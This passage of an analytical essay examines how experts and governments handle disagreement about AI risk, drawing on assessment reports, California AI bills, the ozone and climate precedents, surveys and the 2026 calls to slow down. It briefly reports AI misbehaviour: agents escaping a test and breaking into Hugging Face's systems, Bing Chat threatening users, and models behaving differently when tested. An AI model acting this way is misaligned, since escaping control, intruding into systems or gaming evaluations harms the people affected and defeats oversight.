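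The countries behind the report contribute much less than IPCC members do. For the 2025 edition, the UK government lists advisers from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). For the 2026 edition, 29 countries and the same three organisations nominated advisers. China nominated one, but the United States did not, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the report, which it had backed the year before. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the White House objects to international bodies creating rules for AI.

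The governments that backed the report did not approve its wording. Their nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full control of the content. A disclaimer adds that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of those governments, the chair or any individual contributor. This arrangement lets the team publish every year without governments deleting lines about their own industries. It also means that the 30 countries backing the report support the project but have not committed themselves to any of its findings.

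The text reports disagreement openly. On several subjects the writers found something they could all state and then marked where the agreement stopped.

| Subject | What the writers could state | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems would need several advanced abilities at once, and current ones fall short | How likely it is, and which abilities would be enough |
| Jobs | AI will probably automate a wide range of cognitive tasks | Whether new jobs will make up for lost ones |
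| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Testing | Results before release don't reliably predict what happens afterwards | What thresholds should trigger mandatory safeguards |
| Models that anyone can download (2025 edition) | Assessors should look at the extra risk they add to what already exists | How large that extra risk is |

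Bengio and colleagues' treatment of loss of control is a good model in one respect. They trace the disagreement about this risk to differing expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. A reader can then ask which of the three a particular expert doubts.

However, they report the balance of opinion only as "some" and "others". They cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not. These counts don't show how many experts hold each view, so a reader cannot tell whether the doubters are half the field or a handful.

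### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 researchers met in Singapore in April 2025 and agreed on what AI safety research should cover. They published the result in May as the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It divides the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening once people are using them. It also identifies problems that rival companies and countries could work on together because all would benefit from a solution.

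The participants could agree largely because they left out most of what experts argue about. They did not rank the dangers, estimate the probability of catastrophe or recommend regulations. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% can both want better ways to test a system before its release.

The agreement is useful to research funders, although a long list of worthwhile topics doesn't show which to fund first. The agreement is weaker evidence of opinion across the field, because people who accept an invitation to a conference on AI safety already think the subject deserves work.

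### The UN's scientific panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the closest equivalent to the IPCC so far. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, including two each from the United States and China, and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

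The panel's members took office in February 2026 and released their first text, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), on 1 July. It covers far more subjects than Bengio's other report, including farming, schools, human rights and the many languages that AI systems handle badly. Governments discussed it in Geneva that month, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. Before then, the panel plans short briefs on pressing subjects such as child safety.

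The members describe their text as a "broad consensus" and say that nobody has to endorse every point. They call their agreement "not unilateral", presumably meaning not unanimous. A reader therefore can't tell which findings all 40 accept and which some would have written differently.

The panel's list of what it cannot yet conclude is more precise. Its seven entries include whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains across an economy, what will happen to jobs, and whether existing rules work. On biological weapons, the members write that studies show AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

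Elsewhere they are less careful. They cite one study that found employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, and a Danish study that found almost no effect. They call the contrast evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But the studies also covered different workers and used different methods, either of which could explain the gap. The panel's own list of open questions includes the effect on jobs.

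The panel's passage on elections is an example of compromise wording. It describes robocalls that cloned a head of state's voice to discourage voting, and the annulment of a Romanian presidential election in which a social media platform's role is still disputed. The panel reports that some experts see AI-enabled interference in such cases and others reject that description, but concludes that the examples "may point to a recurring pattern". Both sides could accept that sentence because it doesn't commit them to a view of what happened in Romania.

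The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, so its silence on them does not imply that it judged the risk to be small. In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, weapons and cyberattacks were the leading concern.

#### What the members said about alarm

On 21 September 2026, three panel members in New York discussed the language used to describe AI risk after a reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee. Coxon had claimed that the people building AI think it might wipe out humanity within this decade. The Straits Times reported their replies in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

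Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that scientists should invest in understanding what they do and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa objected that people describe AI risk either as the end of everything or as nothing much, and said the truth was more nuanced. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about. He called for a rational global discussion that includes both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

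All three members rejected shouting, so they agreed about how to talk. Their remarks don't show that they would give similar odds of disaster, although the headline makes them sound as if they hold one position. Bengio was not playing down the danger. In July, he had said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to a Reuters story in The Standard.

Agreement among the three AI texts is not independent confirmation either, because their contributors overlap. Bengio leads two of them and co-wrote the third. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report.

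### Should a conference do it instead?

Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS take the lead in forming a consensus, which he treats as a separate job from gathering evidence. He thinks Bengio's report gathers evidence well and should leave forming a consensus to others. He rules out the AI summits because politics dominates them. At one in 2023, Kamala Harris called for attention to the full range of AI risks, and at another in 2025, her successor as vice president, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

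He suggests cheap trials: a working group that meets all year, a special track for papers, and a conference debate with surveys of researchers before and after. The subjects would be technical. For instance, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to run tests "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not settled which tests qualify. Researchers at NeurIPS could try to agree on which tests are valid and what they cost to run.

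Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by noting that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too and reached consensus through sustained effort. That effort only partly explains the consensus. The warming also grew until it stood out from natural variation, and climate scientists knew from physical theory what to look for. AI researchers could meet every year without getting comparable evidence or theory.

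His other replies are better. People who disagree about which risks come first can still agree on the need for better measurement and on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. For example, researchers accepted the idea of judging downloadable models by the risk they add, while still disagreeing about how much risk that is.

NeurIPS is a sensible place to try this on questions like these. It would be a poor place to rank the risks of AI or estimate the chance of catastrophe, since most attendees are not experts on pathogens, labour markets or war. Companies also employ many of them and fund much of the conference. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this.

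He also warned that competing efforts can fragment a consensus. NeurIPS and the UN panel could still divide the work, because the panel's 40 members can summarise the research but can't show what thousands of researchers accept.

### Why the IPCC's method fits AI imperfectly

An IPCC cycle that began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would finish between late 2027 and late 2030. Even a yearly report can be out of date within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote, using evidence from before December 2025, that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR's estimate for the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time was just over three hours. The two figures may not use exactly the same standard, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

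Bengio's team doesn't require peer review, because waiting for journals would make the delay worse. The writers choose sources for their originality, influence and openness about methods. This makes the report more current and more dependent on the writers' judgement.

Climate scientists can also check one another's data, since several institutes publish temperature records. The companies that make AI hold much of the evidence about it, and they publish only part of what they know about their systems' training data, problems during development and results in internal tests. According to the UN panel, the companies also design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

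Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because training a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Even if an assessment body appoints independent authors, they will still depend on the only people who hold the data.

Tests of AI models can also be misleading. A model may have seen a test's answers during training, or may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Climate scientists also had to correct their thermometer records, but the weather does not behave differently when it is measured.

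Government approval might be the hardest part to copy. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so in a line-by-line negotiation both would have an interest in the wording, much as Saudi Arabia does in sentences about fossil fuels.

### Spotting words that hide disagreement

A finding is informative only if a reasonable expert could have disagreed with it. The IPCC's estimate that people probably caused 0.8 to 1.3 °C of warming is informative because a scientist who believed the figure was 0.4 °C would object. Many statements about AI are compatible with a much wider range of views.

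| Wording | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between AI's abilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | UN panel, 2026 | How likely, by when, and how much harm counts |
| By 2030 progress could slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Which of these the writers expect |
| Developers "could not exclude the possibility" that models would help novices make weapons | The same | Whether the tests found a danger or were too weak to find one |
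| AI "will likely automate" many cognitive tasks | The same | The date, and what probability "likely" stands for |

One way to check a sentence about catastrophe is to ask whether a researcher who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 25% would both accept it. If they would, the sentence can't help a government decide which of them to believe. Both would probably accept every sentence in the table, although the second sentence might still be useful to someone who had assumed that progress must continue.

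When an assessment calls a question "uncertain", readers may not be able to tell whether every expert is unsure or two groups are each confident of opposite answers. Bengio and colleagues usually distinguish these cases, writing that economists "disagree" about jobs but that the balance between cyber attackers and defenders "remains uncertain".

Phrases such as "experts believe" and "there is growing concern" should prompt a reader to ask how many experts hold that view and whether anyone has counted. Where survey data exist, an assessment could include them, for example by printing the spread of estimates from the December 2024 survey of AI researchers next to a sentence saying that experts disagree about the danger.

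## Making policy while experts disagree

An assessment body can simply report that experts disagree, but legislators have to vote for or against a rule. Disagreement among experts has not stalled AI policy altogether, though people often claim that it does. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and South Korea's parliament passed a general law on AI that December, although researchers were deeply divided over the chance of catastrophe. Disagreement could still delay or weaken particular rules. California is a good place to look for that effect because its legislature passed two bills on the same subject a year apart, and the governor vetoed the first and signed the second.

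### How disagreement could hold up a rule

Opponents of a rule first ask for a high standard of proof, such as recorded deaths or losses. Each side then finds experts who support it, and officials who can't judge the science think the two sides are evenly matched, so they ask for more research. If the companies that hold the relevant data don't have to release it, the research resolves little, and the evidence for the rule still doesn't meet the standard.

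US federal agencies generally publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and consider them before issuing a final version. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The research that commenters cited was split almost evenly between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, which no journal has yet reviewed. They also describe a study of congressional committees and think tanks, which found that those aligned with different parties relied on largely different research. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides.

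More evidence doesn't necessarily change a rule, either. In another study they describe, Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a public comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

The cost of a rule matters too, because a government needs experts to agree on the size of a danger mainly when it is considering expensive measures. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion and a rule would cut its likelihood by a tenth. The rule is worth 0.1 × 0.01 × $100 billion, or $100 million, to an expert who puts the chance of disaster at 1%, and $2.5 billion to one who puts it at 25%. Both should support the rule if it is a reporting requirement that costs companies $50 million, but only the second should support it if it is a delay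 that costs them $1 billion. These figures are invented, and a sum in dollars is a poor way to think about extinction.

### The argument over evidence-based policy

In 2024, 17 researchers, including Bommasani and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to keep to existing rules until they understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as normal technology, wrote that estimating the probability of a disaster from AGI is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to check the estimate against.

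Policymakers have good reasons to wait. An early rule may target the wrong systems, and laws are hard to repeal. Experts have also badly misjudged AI's progress, so a rule based on their forecasts could be out of date before it takes effect.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample of what could go wrong. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat became aggressive and threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report that other researchers could learn from. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model to stop insulting a group of people, but subtler biases in how the model describes that group remain. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before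 it exploded.

They also ask readers to guess which of three statements is about AI. In the first, a doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In the second, the physicist Fred Singer argued in 1990 that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third is from members of Congress who opposed an AI bill in 2024. The three sound alike, which shows that a demand for evidence can be used to delay action.

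It doesn't show that the demand is wrong in any given case. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. Singer had a better scientific case, since the IPCC judged in 1990 that the warming so far could be natural. His mistake was to treat that uncertainty as a sufficient reason not to act.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. **Substantive regulation** limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. **Process regulation** governs how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation, because such rules produce the missing evidence.

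They list 15 measures of the second kind, including registering the most advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A government can adopt any of these without first deciding which risk is most serious. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted 14 of the 15 at least in part. The United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, and the United States had partial proposals for two more.

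Their claim that process rules have little downside is too broad. It is convincing for registration, where the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork, but an independent assessment of every advanced system costs more and could delay a release. Documents also cover only what a company has looked for. But their answer to the fear that light rules will lead to heavier ones is strong. If that happens, they say, it will be because the new information persuaded policymakers.

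By July 2025 the two sides had moved much closer. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included most of the 2024 authors, argued that disagreement among experts can prompt governments to speed up the production of evidence. A summary from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, adds that people have used the desire for evidence to block regulation in the past. Bommasani's group wants companies to disclose how they reduce risks and wants legal protection for outsiders who test their systems. The remaining difference is that Casper and colleagues would let governments require outside assessments before release, whereas Bommasani's group speaks of giving companies incentives to allow them.

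### California's first bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, a threshold that no model then on the market met. Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage.

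The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a model and to be able to shut it down completely. They would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm before releasing it, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules, and the bill would have protected employees who reported problems.

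Leading researchers took opposite sides on the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a letter of support with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, calling the bill the minimum needed for effective regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies later supported it. Li, LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, opposed it. Li argued that it would hurt academic research and open-source software, because developers might be held responsible for what others did with their models. Ng wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

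The two sides disagreed about more than the size of the danger. Hinton and LeCun differ on that, but Li objected mainly to the effects the bill would have. An expert who thought catastrophe quite likely could still have agreed with her that the bill was the wrong way to prevent it.

Both houses passed the bill by large majorities in August. Eight of California's members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, arguing in a letter that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill addressed. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta also lobbied against it, but Anthropic concluded, after Wiener amended it, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

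Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a rule based on a model's cost and size could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, such as one involving critical decisions. He wanted rules "rooted in science and fact" that followed an analysis of how AI's abilities were developing. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

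### The working group and the second bill

Newsom asked Li, computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes, and former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead an expert group on the question. All three co-wrote the 2025 *Science* article on evidence-based policy.

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report defines evidence more broadly than Lofgren had, including simulations, adversarial testing and lessons from history as well as harm that has already happened. It stresses that safety is easiest to build into a technology early. It also cites tobacco companies, whose suppression of independent research left consumers less informed and held back stronger state laws. The group recommended more transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, but did not endorse any particular bill.

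Wiener used much of this in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million and used over 10²⁶ calculations | Developers of models above the same computing threshold, with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
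| Safety plan | Write one and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish one and follow it |
| Risky models | Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger |

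In Casper and colleagues' terms, Wiener dropped most of the substantive regulation and kept the process regulation. SB 53 also kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised, but attached much lighter duties to it.

AI researchers still disagreed widely about the chance of catastrophe in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. The main change was in the bill, which now asked for measures that both worried and sceptical people could accept. A law could therefore pass without agreement about the danger.

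Expert disagreement probably contributed to the first bill's failure. Expert critics had been making the same complaint about size that Newsom made, and the bill would have been harder to veto if Li and Ng had joined Hinton and Bengio in supporting it. But he also had economic reasons and heard strong objections from companies and members of his own party. In the same weeks he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, on known harms such as sexual deepfakes. One case isn't enough to tell which influence was decisive.

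People who regard SB 1047 as the better bill can fairly say that the delay did less harm than losing the provisions Wiener gave up. If loss of control is as likely as Hinton fears, those provisions mattered most.

### Ozone and climate

Supporters of early action often cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Researchers disagreed about whether chlorine, solar activity or air movements had caused it.

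Governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, while that dispute was still open. They agreed to freeze the use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the late 1990s. During the same weeks, research aircraft flying into the ozone hole from Chile measured ozone falling sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, which was strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. The protocol required regular scientific reviews, and governments tightened the limits as the evidence improved. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

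When governments acted to protect the ozone layer, the cause of the Antarctic hole was still unsettled, but most scientists accepted that continued emissions would thin the ozone layer worldwide. Scientists had already studied the chemistry in laboratories for 13 years. Casper and colleagues quote Oreskes and Erik Conway, who write that early research on ozone involved "predicting damage before it was detected". That prediction relied on measurable chemical reactions, and AI researchers have no comparable measurements for predicting loss of control.

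The measures were also fairly cheap. A small number of companies made CFCs, the United States had already banned them in most spray cans, and substitutes were being developed. Governments could start with a modest cut while they waited for more evidence. The measures' success supports adopting flexible rules early, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a government could stop the development of a profitable technology because of a disputed forecast.

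Climate policy shows the reverse problem. In July 1997, after the IPCC had reported a human influence on the climate, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or limit rich countries' emissions without limiting those of developing countries. The resolution was about money and fairness, so senators who accepted the science could still vote for it. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990.

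Cutting carbon emissions meant changing how almost everyone travels, heats homes and makes things, so it cost far more than cutting CFCs. Fossil fuel companies also promoted doubt about the science, so it is hard to know how much faster governments would have acted if the public had known how far scientists agreed.

### Does telling the public about a consensus help?

Psychologists have tested the **gateway belief model**, the idea that people who learn that scientists agree on a claim become more likely to believe it, then worry more, and finally support action. In a 2015 experiment, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change. On average, participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose from about 67% to about 80%. Their own beliefs and support for action changed much less.

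The largest test since then, published in 2024 by Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues, covered more than 10,000 people in 27 countries and reached a similar result. The 97% message clearly improved people's estimates of the consensus and slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but it had no direct effect on support for public action. The study tested single messages, and repeated exposure over years might do more, but the evidence so far suggests that awareness of a consensus has little influence on policy.

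An honest message about AI would have to say that researchers are divided about catastrophe. Campaigners tend to simplify this division. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), on the Washington State channel TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median researcher's view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". His description leaves out the outcomes short of extinction that the AI Impacts question also covered.

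Americans may not need to be told that experts agree in order to support action on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. This support for action is already broad, but it may not be strong enough to decide how people vote, since few respondents thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

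### Agreeing on a remedy without agreeing on the danger

In April 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States and more than 5,000 members of the public. Pew identified the experts through AI conference programmes and questioned them in the second half of 2024. The survey found that 56% of the experts expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

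Pew also asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among experts, 56% chose "not far enough", as did 58% of the public, while only about a fifth of each group chose "too far". So people who expected AI to turn out well wanted regulation about as often as people who did not. The question didn't mention any particular rule, though, and respondents may have had different ones in mind. Someone worried about bias in hiring and someone worried about extinction could both answer "not far enough" and still oppose the rules the other wants.

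In the 2026 poll of AI researchers, over half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The poll shows the same pattern, with a much smaller sample. Sandle reported the result in November, and it matches a poll by Cybernews, a news site that covers online security, which questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the poll, gives these answers on the pace of developing the most advanced systems:

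| What should happen to frontier AI development | Share |
|---|---|
| Slow it down | 39.2% |
| Pause it temporarily | 15.7% |
| Keep the current pace | 25.5% |
| Other answers | 19.6% |

The first two rows add up to 54.9%, which is consistent with 56 people out of 102. "Stopping" is too strong a word, since the option was a temporary pause and fewer than one in six chose it. Even if these were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 65%, so the poll can't show that most of the field wants a slowdown. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French account with matching figures, gives a response rate or the exact wording of the question. Playtech warns that the poll is not a consensus of the scientific community.

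The same people disagreed about the main danger over the next ten years. Of them, 37.9% chose deliberate misuse by humans, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% chose misalignment. More of them supported slowing or pausing than chose any one danger. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so some optimists may want a slowdown too, although the published figures don't show how the answers overlap.

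Earlier surveys found less support for slowing down. In the 2024 UCL survey, about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. In the AI Impacts survey that December, respondents were evenly split between wanting slower and faster progress. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of 2026, but the three groups answered different questions, and nobody has asked comparable samples the same question before and after the incidents.

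### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 signed it, including senior executives. Two weeks earlier, AI agents from OpenAI had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

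The condition in that request made it easier to sign. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A colleague who thought that unlikely could still want a way to slow down. The signatures are evidence of serious concern inside the companies, but like those on the 2023 statement, they can't show what share of employees agree.

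The warnings became sharper in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Two days later, Jacob Coxon gave his own warning when he resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who felt unable to slow down safely on their own and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone.

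The following weekend Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all supported slowing AI development, which TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) calls a rare show of unity among rivals. Amodei wrote in his essay that within six to 12 months a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over large parts of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as Rai recounts in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. Unlike a probability of extinction, this forecast can be checked within a year.

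Trump rejected a slowdown because, he said, it would give China an advantage. He did not base his argument on doubts about the science. He had already signed executive orders to limit regulation by states such as California, and another in mid-2026 that set up a voluntary system for evaluating advanced models and giving the government early access to them. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but it is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

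The accord covers several of the process measures that both sides of the evidence debate support, but it doesn't compel companies to adopt them, which Casper and colleagues think is essential. They argue that companies tend to disclose what reflects well on them when they can choose, and that lawyers often advise businesses not to put dangers in writing because the documents could be used against them in a lawsuit. An auditor can reduce that problem only if the company shows it everything relevant.

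A bill that would create federal rules has also had little momentum. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the proposal by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan. In November, TVW still described the administration's approach as a voluntary partnership rather than a strict mandate.

Rivalry is a better explanation than scientific disagreement for why AI development has not slowed. Companies that agree they should slow down still lose customers and staff if they do it alone, and each government worries that it would fall behind the others. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Disagreement among scientists helps a government that has already decided against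 a slowdown, because it can quote a prominent sceptic such as LeCun.

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts about the period to 2035. More than 80% expected the governance of AI to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with the technology, though the experts disagreed about almost everything else.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Of those surveyed, 61% thought the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI was already at or above the highest level at which they would continue to pursue American leadership in AI. They answered before the summer's incidents. Even so, one respondent expected that, with no clear risk assessment and with pressure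 at home to deregulate, safety would "continue to occupy a back seat".

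## Judging how far industry shapes the agenda

Companies that would have to pay for a new rule gain time when experts seem to disagree. Some have paid to make a scientific disagreement look larger than it was, which historians call manufactured doubt. Critics suspect AI companies of manufacturing doubt too, but some also accuse them of exaggerating remote dangers to get rules that suit them.

### How tobacco and oil companies used doubt

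In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The next month they ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," in more than 400 newspapers. In it they told readers that scientists did not agree on the causes of lung cancer and promised to pay for research.

The tobacco companies' committee hired Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist who believed that cancer was largely hereditary. It paid for research into other possible causes, so the companies could describe smoking as one possibility among many without needing to fake anything. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", because it was the best way to compete with the facts the public already knew.

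Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured the effect of industry money in a 1998 study of 106 review articles on passive smoking. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 31 of the articles, and 29 of those 31 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was harmless. Only 10 of the 75 articles by other authors (13%) reached that conclusion. The quality of the articles didn't explain the difference.

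The oil company Exxon had good global warming forecasts of its own. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected the projections that the company's scientists had made or reported since 1977. They projected an average of 0.2 °C of warming per decade, and between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on the test. The scientists also expected human influence on the climate to become detectable around 2000, close to when the IPCC first called that influence "likely".

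The company's public position was different. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing in 1997 that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years before, and in 2000 the company ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". ExxonMobil denies that it hid what it knew, and its scientists did publish some of their work in journals, though few voters read those journals.

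Oil companies and their allies also demanded certainty. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, drafted a plan to cast doubt on climate science. Under the plan, success meant that ordinary citizens recognised the uncertainties in the science, so no one had to prove that the planet wasn't warming.

A few scientists lent their names to both causes. The physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute $45 million for medical research and later became a prominent critic of climate science. He had earned his reputation in solid-state physics, not in medicine or climate science.

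### AI companies are inside the field

Most of the organised opposition to climate science came from outside the field. The sociologist Robert Brulle traced $558 million that 140 foundations gave between 2003 and 2010 to 91 organisations opposing climate action. Most of these organisations were think tanks and campaign groups, and they spent only part of the money on climate. Climate scientists mostly worked at universities and public agencies, which also kept the temperature records. An outsider could often spot manufactured doubt by checking who paid the doubter and whether that person studied the climate.

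The same question is much less useful for AI. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, measures industry's role in the field.

| Measure | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in the US who take jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | About 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an author from industry | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
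| Largest AI models built by industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |

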